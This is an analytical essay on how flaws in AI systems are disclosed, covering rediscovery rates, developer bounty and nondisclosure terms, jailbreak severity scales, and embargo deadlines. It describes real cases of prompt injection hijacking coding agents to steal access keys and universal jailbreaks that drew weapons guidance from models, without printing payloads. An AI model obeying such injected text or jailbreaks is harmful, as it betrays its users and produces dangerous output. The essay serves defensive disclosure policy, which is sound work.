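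These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original counted some reports that Google's automated testing system had duplicated or that one person had submitted twice. It also suggested that up to a third of the previously unknown flaws detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government had kept secret. Herr and colleagues dropped that estimate in the revision.

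Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation found much lower figures in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They studied 207 flaws from a private research group and found that only 5.76% became public within a year. RAND's press release, as quoted by the security company Flashpoint, put the average time from private discovery to public disclosure at 6.9 years.

Converting the three-month figures into daily rates shows the size of the disagreement:

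| Data | Rediscovered within three months | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private collection | Under 1% | Below about 0.0001 |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 0.0011 |
| Android | 20.2% | 0.0025 |

Herr and colleagues dispute RAND's low rate because the collection is small and secret and only 61% of its records had accurate dates. The studies also made different comparisons. RAND compared public discoveries with the flaws in its collection, which was meant to resemble what a sophisticated government might hold. Herr and colleagues compared flaws that any two people reported to the same developer.

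Both could be roughly right about the flaws they examined. Injections against popular agents seem closer to the Chrome and Android flaws, because many people are looking for them and each one is easy to test.

Neither study directly measures the model's input, which is how soon *attackers* find something. Criminals rarely report flaws to developers, and honest researchers mostly stop reporting them once a patch is out, so Herr and colleagues think their figures are likely too low. The rediscovery rate also isn't constant. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within the first month. This is partly because the records stop when a patch appears, but some flaws are also much easier to find than others. In data from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, rediscovery was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down.

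All these estimates predate AI systems that search for software flaws, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that rediscovery was rising. This is expected partly because people who use the same tools tend to find the same things. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when both Google's automated tester and an outsider found it, and noted that attackers may also use widely available tools. If thousands of people ask the same few AI models to attack the same agent, many will probably find similar attacks.

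An attacker also doesn't need the same payload, since any wording with the same effect works. The illustrative rate of 0.02, at which attackers would rediscover 83% of payloads within 90 days, is far above the historical figures. It may still be more accurate than those figures for a simple injection against a popular agent, though this is a guess.

### Five conditions

The model and the arguments behind it suggest five conditions under which withholding should reduce harm:

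1. A fix exists, or will exist before the embargo ends, and users can get it. Otherwise A is mostly harm postponed, although the delay may give operators time to restrict what their agents can do.
2. Rediscovery is slow compared with the length of the embargo, so that λT is small.
3. The dangerous detail is separable from the information that people need for defence. If the explanation is enough to rebuild the payload, r is close to 1.
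4. Recipients do not leak, which depends on how many there are as well as how careful each one is.
5. The defenders who need the detail get it, which keeps D small.

A serious failure on any one of rediscovery, separability or leaks is enough to ruin the plan, because the factors multiply. In the slow-rediscovery case, raising r from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces S from 0.45 to 0.06. Even if no recipient leaked anything, S would rise only to 0.08.

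The last two conditions often conflict. With the same illustrative numbers, sharing the payload with ten recipients gives an S of 0.60, and sharing it with 400 gives about 0.01. Swire noted in 2001 that if Microsoft tried to tell only its authorised representatives how to repair a flaw in its email program, it would have to tell thousands of people, and hackers would probably hear of it soon.

Withholding is most promising when one developer can fix the model for everyone, because very few people then need the payload. If every company that runs an agent has to build its own defence and needs the payload to test it, the researcher probably can't share the payload with all of them and still keep it secret.

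## How are findings about manipulated agents disclosed today?

When one developer can repair the model for everyone, a researcher's obvious first step is to tell that developer. In late 2026, how the report is received depends heavily on the kind of finding. A researcher who has hijacked another person's agent can usually find a channel for reporting it, though the vendor may never warn its users. If the finding is a way to talk a model out of its own safeguards, there may be no channel, or only one that requires the researcher to agree to keep the finding confidential.

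### Which reports developers accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Only 8% of companies that develop models had no channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine learning platforms.

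Of the policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it and 4 excluded them, while of those that mentioned jailbreaks, 3 accepted reports and 8 excluded them. The numbers are small and the data end in August 2025, but the companies' reasons explain the difference. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. A hijacked agent, by contrast, usually harms someone other than the attacker.

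Companies were most willing to accept a report of a flaw when their policies defined the flaw by its result, such as access to another customer's data. A researcher may therefore do better to focus a report on the result, such as a stolen access key, than on the prompt that caused it. Reporting a flaw that the policy doesn't mention can also be worthwhile. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run their own code, although Piao and colleagues note that its policy doesn't mention AI flaws.

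The largest developers' terms mostly follow this pattern. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws that may not count as security vulnerabilities, accepts reports of outside text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent. It also covers OpenAI's agents performing forbidden actions on the company's own website at scale, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs reports of harmful content elsewhere, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The May 2026 terms of Anthropic's security bounty exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them.

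Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who find and report jailbreaks, conclude in their August 2026 essay *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, such as a thumbs-down button, which leave no room to describe how a jailbreak works.

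SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide variety of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report, but a researcher who hears nothing more can't tell whether it has become safe to publish.

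Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from replying, because a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but outsiders could not tell whether the cause was legal fear or an understaffed safety team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that concerns weapons. Anthropic's email address is a partial exception. Its bounty promises a reply within three business days and protection from legal action, but it excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether those promises cover them.

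### What researchers must agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened for applications in April 2026 and offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five of the program's biology questions. Applicants to the current version give OpenAI their name, affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants sign a nondisclosure agreement. Under the April terms, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, requires participants to get the company's consent before revealing even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

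These agreements keep working payloads away from attackers, which matters a great deal when the subject is biological weapons. But they have no end date, and they cover the existence of a weakness as well as the text that exploits it, so every layer of a finding stays with one recipient. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the researcher may not be free to tell the competitor.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit secrecy to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. This tiered disclosure would keep most of the protection that the current agreements give. It might also bring in people who now refuse to sign them, some of whom publish their jailbreaks on social media instead.

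Anthropic's terms for ordinary security flaws are milder. They support researchers' right to publish and let them report similar flaws to other companies. But they ask researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission. They set no deadline for Anthropic to do so, so a researcher who follows them could wait indefinitely.

Anthropic's most open channel is a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking. The programme covers its model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a nondisclosure agreement. They can also report it to other affected vendors, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about weapons because it came under more outside pressure over hacking. The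 timing supports their view, since Anthropic announced the programme on 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5.

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak had led to those restrictions. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got Fable 5 to reveal information useful for cyberattacks. The seriousness of the jailbreak remained in dispute.

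Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the jailbreak minor, but others with access to those models and to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. There was no agreed scale for deciding how much such a result matters.

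Anthropic has since published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

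The sum gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. If the answer to the first question is that a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to the flaw in Log4j, the logging software. This would have been serious in December 2021, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

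The last question makes the score depend partly on disclosure. A technique scores 0 on this question if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is already public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity score even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. This is reasonable as a measure of current danger, but it also gives a developer an argument for keeping reporters quiet.

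The scale would not work well for hijacked agents. An injection that makes an assistant forward its user's email gives the attacker no hacking expertise, so it would probably score zero on the first question. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want something similar for other dangers, where developers still grade reports by rubrics that researchers can't see. They propose independent appeals and rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Both seem worthwhile, because a developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to underrate successful attacks.

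### Three vendors that paid and kept quiet

Coding agents provide the clearest evidence of what vendors do after accepting a report. In a case known as "Comment and Control", the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, Microsoft's site where programmers store and discuss code. The agents all worked on GitHub, and he could steal access keys through each of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the companies responded.

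Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive data. When he confirmed that it could, Anthropic raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and, in November, paid him $100. GitHub first dismissed the flaw as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed amount. Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation, but none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier for a software flaw.

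Security scanners don't flag flaws without a CVE, so companies running older versions may never have learned that they were exposed. The bounties also show that payment can be only loosely related to severity. Under its May 2026 terms, Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to describe a risk in its documentation. If the same rule applied in 2025, Guan's payment reflected how Anthropic chose to respond, not the damage an attacker could have done.

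The security firm Novee presented another set of findings about coding agents at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The flaws affected Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and each occurred in the vendor's own code repositories with default settings. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that all three vendors released mitigations.

| Vendor | Response to "Comment and Control" | Response to the Black Hat findings |
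|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 and a change to its documentation | Several patches and a CVE |
| Google | An undisclosed payment | A severity rating of 10.0, the maximum, and stricter rules on what its agent trusts when it runs unattended |
| GitHub | $500 | Not among the vendors |
| OpenAI | Not among the vendors | A safer setup for its own repository and a warning in its documentation |

Novee's researchers traced the problem to the software around the models, which controls an agent's tools and permissions. This may have made it easier to assign a CVE, since that software has numbered versions that a vendor can patch. But the agents Guan attacked also had versions, and the only CVE in Underhill's account is Anthropic's. Google gave its own flaw the highest possible rating, so severity doesn't determine whether users get a CVE.

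An advisory can matter even after a vendor has fixed its own system. OpenAI fixed its repository, but Novee warned that customers with similar setups might still be vulnerable. A vendor can't fix those setups itself, so the customers need to know what to change.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

A flaw in one agent often affects others, but researchers currently have to tell each vendor separately. Longpre and colleagues audited 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Three let reporters stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on one from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI. Only Google and CERT/CC asked on their forms whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, though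 recipients said they needed to know this to decide what to fix first.

The audit found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may share the flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) points out that informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Some researchers will presumably tell only one developer.

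Reporters enter the information only once in FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response. They first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise they fill in at least six fields, download a standardised report and choose which developers, agencies and databases should receive it. The system doesn't keep a central store of reports, so a break-in should expose less than one at an ordinary portal.

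FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, it can send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff can review them, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors and issue a CVE. This could help in cases like Guan's, where the vendors assigned no CVE.

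FLARE-AI makes it easier to report a flaw to many recipients, including developers and public incident databases. A developer may need the payload, but a public database should get only a summary, so the researcher would apparently have to prepare two reports. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who submitters are, grade jailbreaks by a common rubric, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund financed by developers, and report how long each model took to fix.

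The main advantage of the clearinghouse is that no single developer could bury a finding or grade it in private. But it would hold unrepaired jailbreaks for many models, making it an attractive target, and it would depend on money from the companies it judged. The extra risk of a leak is probably acceptable for an attack that works on every developer's models, but not for one that works on a single model, so the clearinghouse would have to test each jailbreak on many developers' models before circulating it.

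### What authors keep back

Researchers decide for themselves what to withhold from their papers, and some have better reasons than others. *ADVERSA*, the study of long conversations whose author notified no vendor, withholds the descriptions of two of its test objectives and offers summaries to "verified AI safety researchers". It doesn't explain how researchers would be verified, so a reader can't tell whether the author would want a university address, a personal recommendation or just a plausible email.

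*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) studies injections that wait for a trigger before they act. It is withholding its dataset, its attack generator and the details of attacks on particular systems until every affected vendor has had a standard period for repairs. Both the generator and the paper's detector are available to "vetted researchers" on request. Restricting the detector is harder to justify because it is a defence, and someone running an agent may need protection without being a researcher. *Voluntary Servitude* published its defence immediately.

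Other authors doubt that secrecy achieves much. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a jailbreak of GPT-5.4 that its authors reported to OpenAI before publishing. They argue that concealing the method would do little for security, because anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. But an attack that is easy to use may still be hard to find, in which case publishing it could help many attackers who would never have thought of it. The authors redact the harmful examples in their prompts and offer the model's full outputs on request for legitimate research.

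*GitInject* (2026), a study of injections against coding agents, makes a better case for openness. The researchers gave GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full details, then released their attack scenarios after an agreed period. They argue that the weakness isn't obscure, that anyone can look up which projects use the vulnerable settings, and that maintainers can apply simple countermeasures today if they know about them. Attackers would probably find such a flaw soon anyway, and too many defenders need the details for researchers to tell them all in private.

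The argument for openness is even stronger when attackers are already using the attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) presents about 15,300 injections collected from live websites. The published collection leaves out web addresses and other identifying details but includes the injections themselves, because developers need to see them to test their agents against them. At least one attacker already had each injection. Publishing them could still spread the more effective ones to people who hadn't seen them, but it helps attackers less than publishing 15,300 new ones would.

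### Can anyone patch prompt injection?

Most of these arrangements assume that a developer who learns of an attack can do something about it before the public finds out. Bargury (2025) rejects that assumption in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. He argues that when a vendor blocks one prompt, another that works will often surface the same day, and that calling the problem fixed gives users a false sense of safety. Vendors choose how much power to give an agent, and more power makes it more useful to both its user and an attacker. Public demonstrations let customers judge that choice, which private reports hide from them.

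Bargury would therefore treat injections like malware. When security companies find a new piece of malware, they share its hash, a short code that identifies the file, so that everyone can block it. They don't privately report it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Bargury would use private disclosure only for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which vendors can correct.

The comparison with malware has a weakness. A malware hash is safe to publish because nobody can recover the malware from it. Injections can be hashed too, but changing one word changes the hash, so defenders would still need the injection's text or an explanation of it. Bargury makes a stronger case for the limits of private reporting than for what should replace it.

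Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute a claim they attribute to Google, that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across many disciplines. They say some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new filter within about two weeks that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

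The evidence for injections is similarly mixed, since GPT-5.6 resisted the old attacks from Gray Swan's contest but not all of the new ones. Developers can do more than block individual strings, so telling them about attacks is useful, but they will not solve the problem within any private warning period. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already observed that patches for machine learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly, and recommended that disclosures emphasise ways to limit the damage.

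MLCommons, whose jailbreak benchmark withholds its prompts, also holds that jailbreaks can become rarer and less harmful but can't be completely prevented. In the benchmark's paper, Maple and colleagues, unusually, would tell developers only the general cause of a failure and not show them the test prompts. Authorised auditors could therefore see more than the company that has to fix the failure.

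That makes sense for a benchmark, which has to remain a fair test, but it would be a bad rule for a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a single product, because the vendor needs a working example to reproduce the problem. As a reasonable compromise, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to give representative, reproducible examples of each flaw but may hold back some attacks to check later whether the fix works.

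Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, also makes the possibility of a fix part of its rules. It applies different procedures to two kinds of flaw:

| | Security vulnerability | Behavioural flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A reproducible and clearly undesirable weakness that attackers could soon use to do real harm, and for which a specific, feasible fix exists | Most other problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, flattery or manipulation of users |
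| Warning to the developer | Generally before publication | Decided case by case |
| Time before publication | Generally no more than 60 days, unless both sides agree to extend it and the developer is making a real effort | No set period |

When deciding how to disclose a behavioural flaw, Transluce considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. The case for publishing at once is good if consumers could use the information to choose a safer product and attackers would gain little from it. This approach suits research on AI that persuades people.

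Findings about hijacked agents can fall into either category. If an agent leaks access keys because of a bad default setting, the vendor can change the setting, and a 60-day limit makes sense. The model's general tendency to obey text it finds on a web page is closer to what the policy calls "an unsolved scientific problem". A single finding often includes both. A researcher could give the vendor time to change the setting while immediately telling the public that the model remains easy to manipulate, provided the warning doesn't point attackers to the setting.

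Transluce's policy lets it skip the advance warning for developers that offer researchers no legal protection or have retaliated against them, which gives developers a reason to treat researchers better. But the policy also allows for evaluations under binding nondisclosure agreements that may prevent Transluce from following it. A developer that gives an evaluator privileged access can therefore still insist on the kind of secrecy that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise.

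## What do embargoes on software vulnerabilities show?

Researchers were setting disclosure deadlines like Transluce's 60 days for ordinary software long before there were AI agents, so there is a long record of how vendors respond to them. That record supports deadlines. It is less clear that keeping a vulnerability secret before the deadline still protects people for as long as it used to, and in November 2026 teams at Google and Anthropic both announced that they would shorten the secrecy period.

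### From report to write-up

An embargo starts when a researcher sends the vendor a technical description of a flaw, often with a small program that demonstrates it. The vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes and tests a patch. Meanwhile, an authorised organisation, often the vendor, gives the flaw a CVE number. The vendor then releases the patch with an advisory that cites the number, and customers install the patch. The researcher publishes a technical write-up on the day of the release or some weeks later.

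Secrecy about a software flaw comes from an agreement among the people who know about it, or from a policy that one of them has announced, not from its CVE number. Speakers at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) described the catalogue as a naming system, which doesn't rank flaws by priority. A vendor can reserve a number while the details are private, or assign one to a flaw that is already public.

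Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, went through all these steps in 2026. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, independently found both some weeks later. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on almost any server with PHP without logging in. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers released the patches, along with a CVE number and a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10 for each flaw.

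In the last two days, before the patches were ready, the EU's cyber agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites went down. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) calls the process in some ways a model of cooperation that broke down "at the moment of truth". Still, organisations need only an early warning to take a site offline, and that warning can be part of the plan, as it was for OpenSSL in 2016.

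### Why deadlines replaced open-ended secrecy

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when a flaw became public, on the theory that publishing before a fix exposes users for no good reason. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Researchers were also seeing more evidence that attackers found or bought the same flaws, so these delays could leave users exposed. When Project Zero started in 2014, it therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, with or without a patch.

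CERT/CC set a default embargo of 45 days in 2000. Dahlman (2026) points out in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the private mailing lists on which Linux distributors warn each other allow at most 14 days. Distributors need less time because they mostly repackage fixes that others have written. Project Zero wanted its limit to be "ambitious, fair, and realistically achievable", which is a judgement about what vendors can manage. None of these limits was based on measurements of how long a flaw stays secret.

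By its own count, Project Zero has extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors, which stayed under embargo for 216 days. By default, Project Zero also doesn't share its reports with other organisations that a flaw affects, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who is included. Microsoft, by contrast, warns selected security companies early.

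### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

A software vendor pays for the patch, but its customers bear most of the damage from an attack, so a vendor left to itself will probably take longer to fix a flaw than its customers would like. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models this situation formally. In the model, a planner acting for the public sets the period of secrecy, knowing that its length will affect how quickly and how well the vendor repairs the flaw.

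The best-known measurement comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), which combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch on a given day, so a 1% chance would rise to about 2.4%. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. They were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, and Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC's contacts and analysis may explain this. If so, a good coordinator helps in addition to a deadline.

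Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted raw data the team had released on how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and the curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Such a plot can mislead, because public and private flaws may differ in other ways. If reporters tend to keep the most severe flaws private, and vendors patch severe flaws first, patches will appear to come faster after private reports, whatever effect publicity has. Any estimate from such data therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for those differences.

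The study also measured the effect of disclosure more than the effect of threatening it. A flaw that is already public is more urgent for a vendor than one that will become public in three months. And if immediate disclosure shortens the wait for a patch by 29 days, users are still exposed for the rest of the wait to everyone who has read the announcement. The result therefore supports setting a deadline, but only weakly supports publishing at once.

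Project Zero's own figures are more direct evidence about deadlines. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 flaws by that February, 85% of them within 90 days. For the 73 flaws reported and fixed since October 2014, the share was 95%. The second figure overstates the policy's success, because only about four and a half months had passed and flaws that were still open weren't counted. Willis (2020), which covers a longer period, puts the share at 97.7% for 2019, whereas some fixes in 2014 took more than six months.

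The fullest count runs from February 2015, when Project Zero began to offer 14 extra days to vendors that were nearly ready, to July 2025:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |

Project Zero adds the first two rows and reports that 96.9% of flaws met the deadline. The number of vendors that needed the extension suggests that many of them time their work to the deadline, as one would expect if the deadline were prompting the work.

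These figures leave out flaws that vendors decline to fix. Schoen (2022) counted 14 such flaws among 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. There is also no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have happened without the deadlines. Some of it may also have delayed fixes for flaws that other people reported, because Project Zero understands that certain vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. A small company that copies the policy shouldn't expect the response that Google gets. Even so, one vendor became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates because of the policy. Deadlines probably work, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

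### What changed in 2026

Project Zero's 90-day deadline made sense when a flaw usually stayed private for months and people wrote every patch by hand. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that neither is true any more, because AI models can help write fixes and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 days for all flaws.

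If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days before sharing full technical details, down from 45. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a technical standard. The limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days. Anthropic also admitted that a backlog of serious flaws had passed its existing 90-day deadline without publication, which suggests that even the organisation that sets a deadline may find it hard to enforce. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

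Three days earlier, Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, had announced that Project Zero would also move to 30 days, but in stages. Under the old rule, set out in Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that patched in time got another 30 days before the details came out, so that users could install the patch. The new rule ignores the date of the patch:

| Patch released on | Old rule | From 13 November 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 3 January 2028 |
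|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Details on day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

For now, a vendor that patches quickly gets more secrecy than before, unless it asks Project Zero to publish early. The change will also affect slower vendors.

Silvanovich stopped waiting after a patch to publish the details of a flaw, because attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Withholding the details therefore creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic evidently still sees some value in its 30-day wait. If Silvanovich is right about attackers, that wait mostly keeps the details from defenders, who seldom have time to analyze a patch themselves.

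The two policies also differ on severity. Project Zero ignores it because a flaw's severity doesn't change the chance that an attacker will find it. Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious flaws, which adds pressure to fix them first. But serious flaws also do the most damage if the deadline passes before they are patched, so severity can justify either a shorter or a longer deadline.

Neither organisation has published a rediscovery rate to support its decision. The PHP case fits their account, because two teams found the same flaws within weeks and both used GPT-5.6 Sol. If the average wait were seven weeks, λ would be about 0.02 a day, the faster of the two illustrative rates in the model of withholding, but a single famous case can't establish an average. Calif also said that it had used only generally available models, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.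 Attackers had access to the same models, but may not have known PHP's history as well.

The model also treated the vendor's speed as fixed, but the case for short deadlines depends on making the vendor faster. If λ is 0.02 and a vendor takes 80 days to release a patch, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw first is about 80%. If a tighter deadline gets the patch out in 25 days, the chance falls to 39%. With λ at 0.002, the same improvement only lowers it from 15% to 5%, so a faster patch helps much more when rediscovery is common. But if the vendor still needs 80 days, a 30-day deadline gives every attacker the details 50 days before the patch.

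Vendors raised this worry with Project Zero. They also warned that they would fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones, or would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. For these reasons, Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually. Evidence from the CVE Program's forum is mixed on whether vendors can fix flaws faster. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. Ken Williams of Broadcom, a chip and software company, warned that AI can find a real flaw and then recommend a poor fix.

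### The maintainers' debate

Volunteers maintain much open-source software and may not have Capital One's resources. In late April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, asked a public security mailing list whether embargoes still served a purpose. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop trying to keep such flaws secret.

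His practical reasons were at least as strong. Stanley (2026) explained the next day, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that his projects were handling so many reports in private that accidents kept breaking embargoes before the fixes were ready. Overworked developers were using public AI services to handle reports still under embargo. If he made each report public on arrival, the whole community could help fix it, not just a few exhausted coordinators.

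Colleagues who favoured embargoes told him that new data took about six months to reach a public model, well beyond his projects' 90-day maximum embargo. They also thought that searching with AI was slow and expensive. They argued that anyone could find the same flaw with the same model only in the sense that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money.

Dahlman proposed basing embargoes on how much a flaw cost to find, distinguishing one that a small open model finds on a desktop computer from one that Anthropic finds by spending tens of thousands of dollars on computing. This seems a better basis than whether AI was involved, and the reporter usually knows the cost. That cost can fall quickly, though, as cheaper models improve. Dahlman also argued that publishing flaws would not reduce the workload, because AI had sped up reporting more than repair and each public emergency would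 interrupt the people writing patches.

Stanley eventually told his colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed in May to other maintainers who seemed to share Stanley's original view, including those of the Linux kernel and of three programs that look up internet addresses.

The volume of reports was still high in July, when participants in the CVE Program's forum described duplicates, false positives and invented flaws, and said the pace was hard to sustain. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check AI-found flaws and remove duplicates. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, Gold Eagle passes flaws on through the platform that CERT/CC's parent institute runs for coordinated disclosure. Anthropic says it will send a patch with its reports where possible,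 and will agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. OpenAI promised in *Patch the Planet* (2026), its June announcement of the programme that led to the PHP find, that security engineers would review findings first. Such help matters more as deadlines shrink, because a maintainer who takes three weeks to reach a report has only about nine days of a 30-day limit left to fix the flaw.

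### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the PHP patch, OpenAI proposed a general procedure for critical flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, its account of the case, describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also point AI models at the fix to look for ways around it.
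2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, for instance, or a security company might write filters that block the attack.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators to install it.

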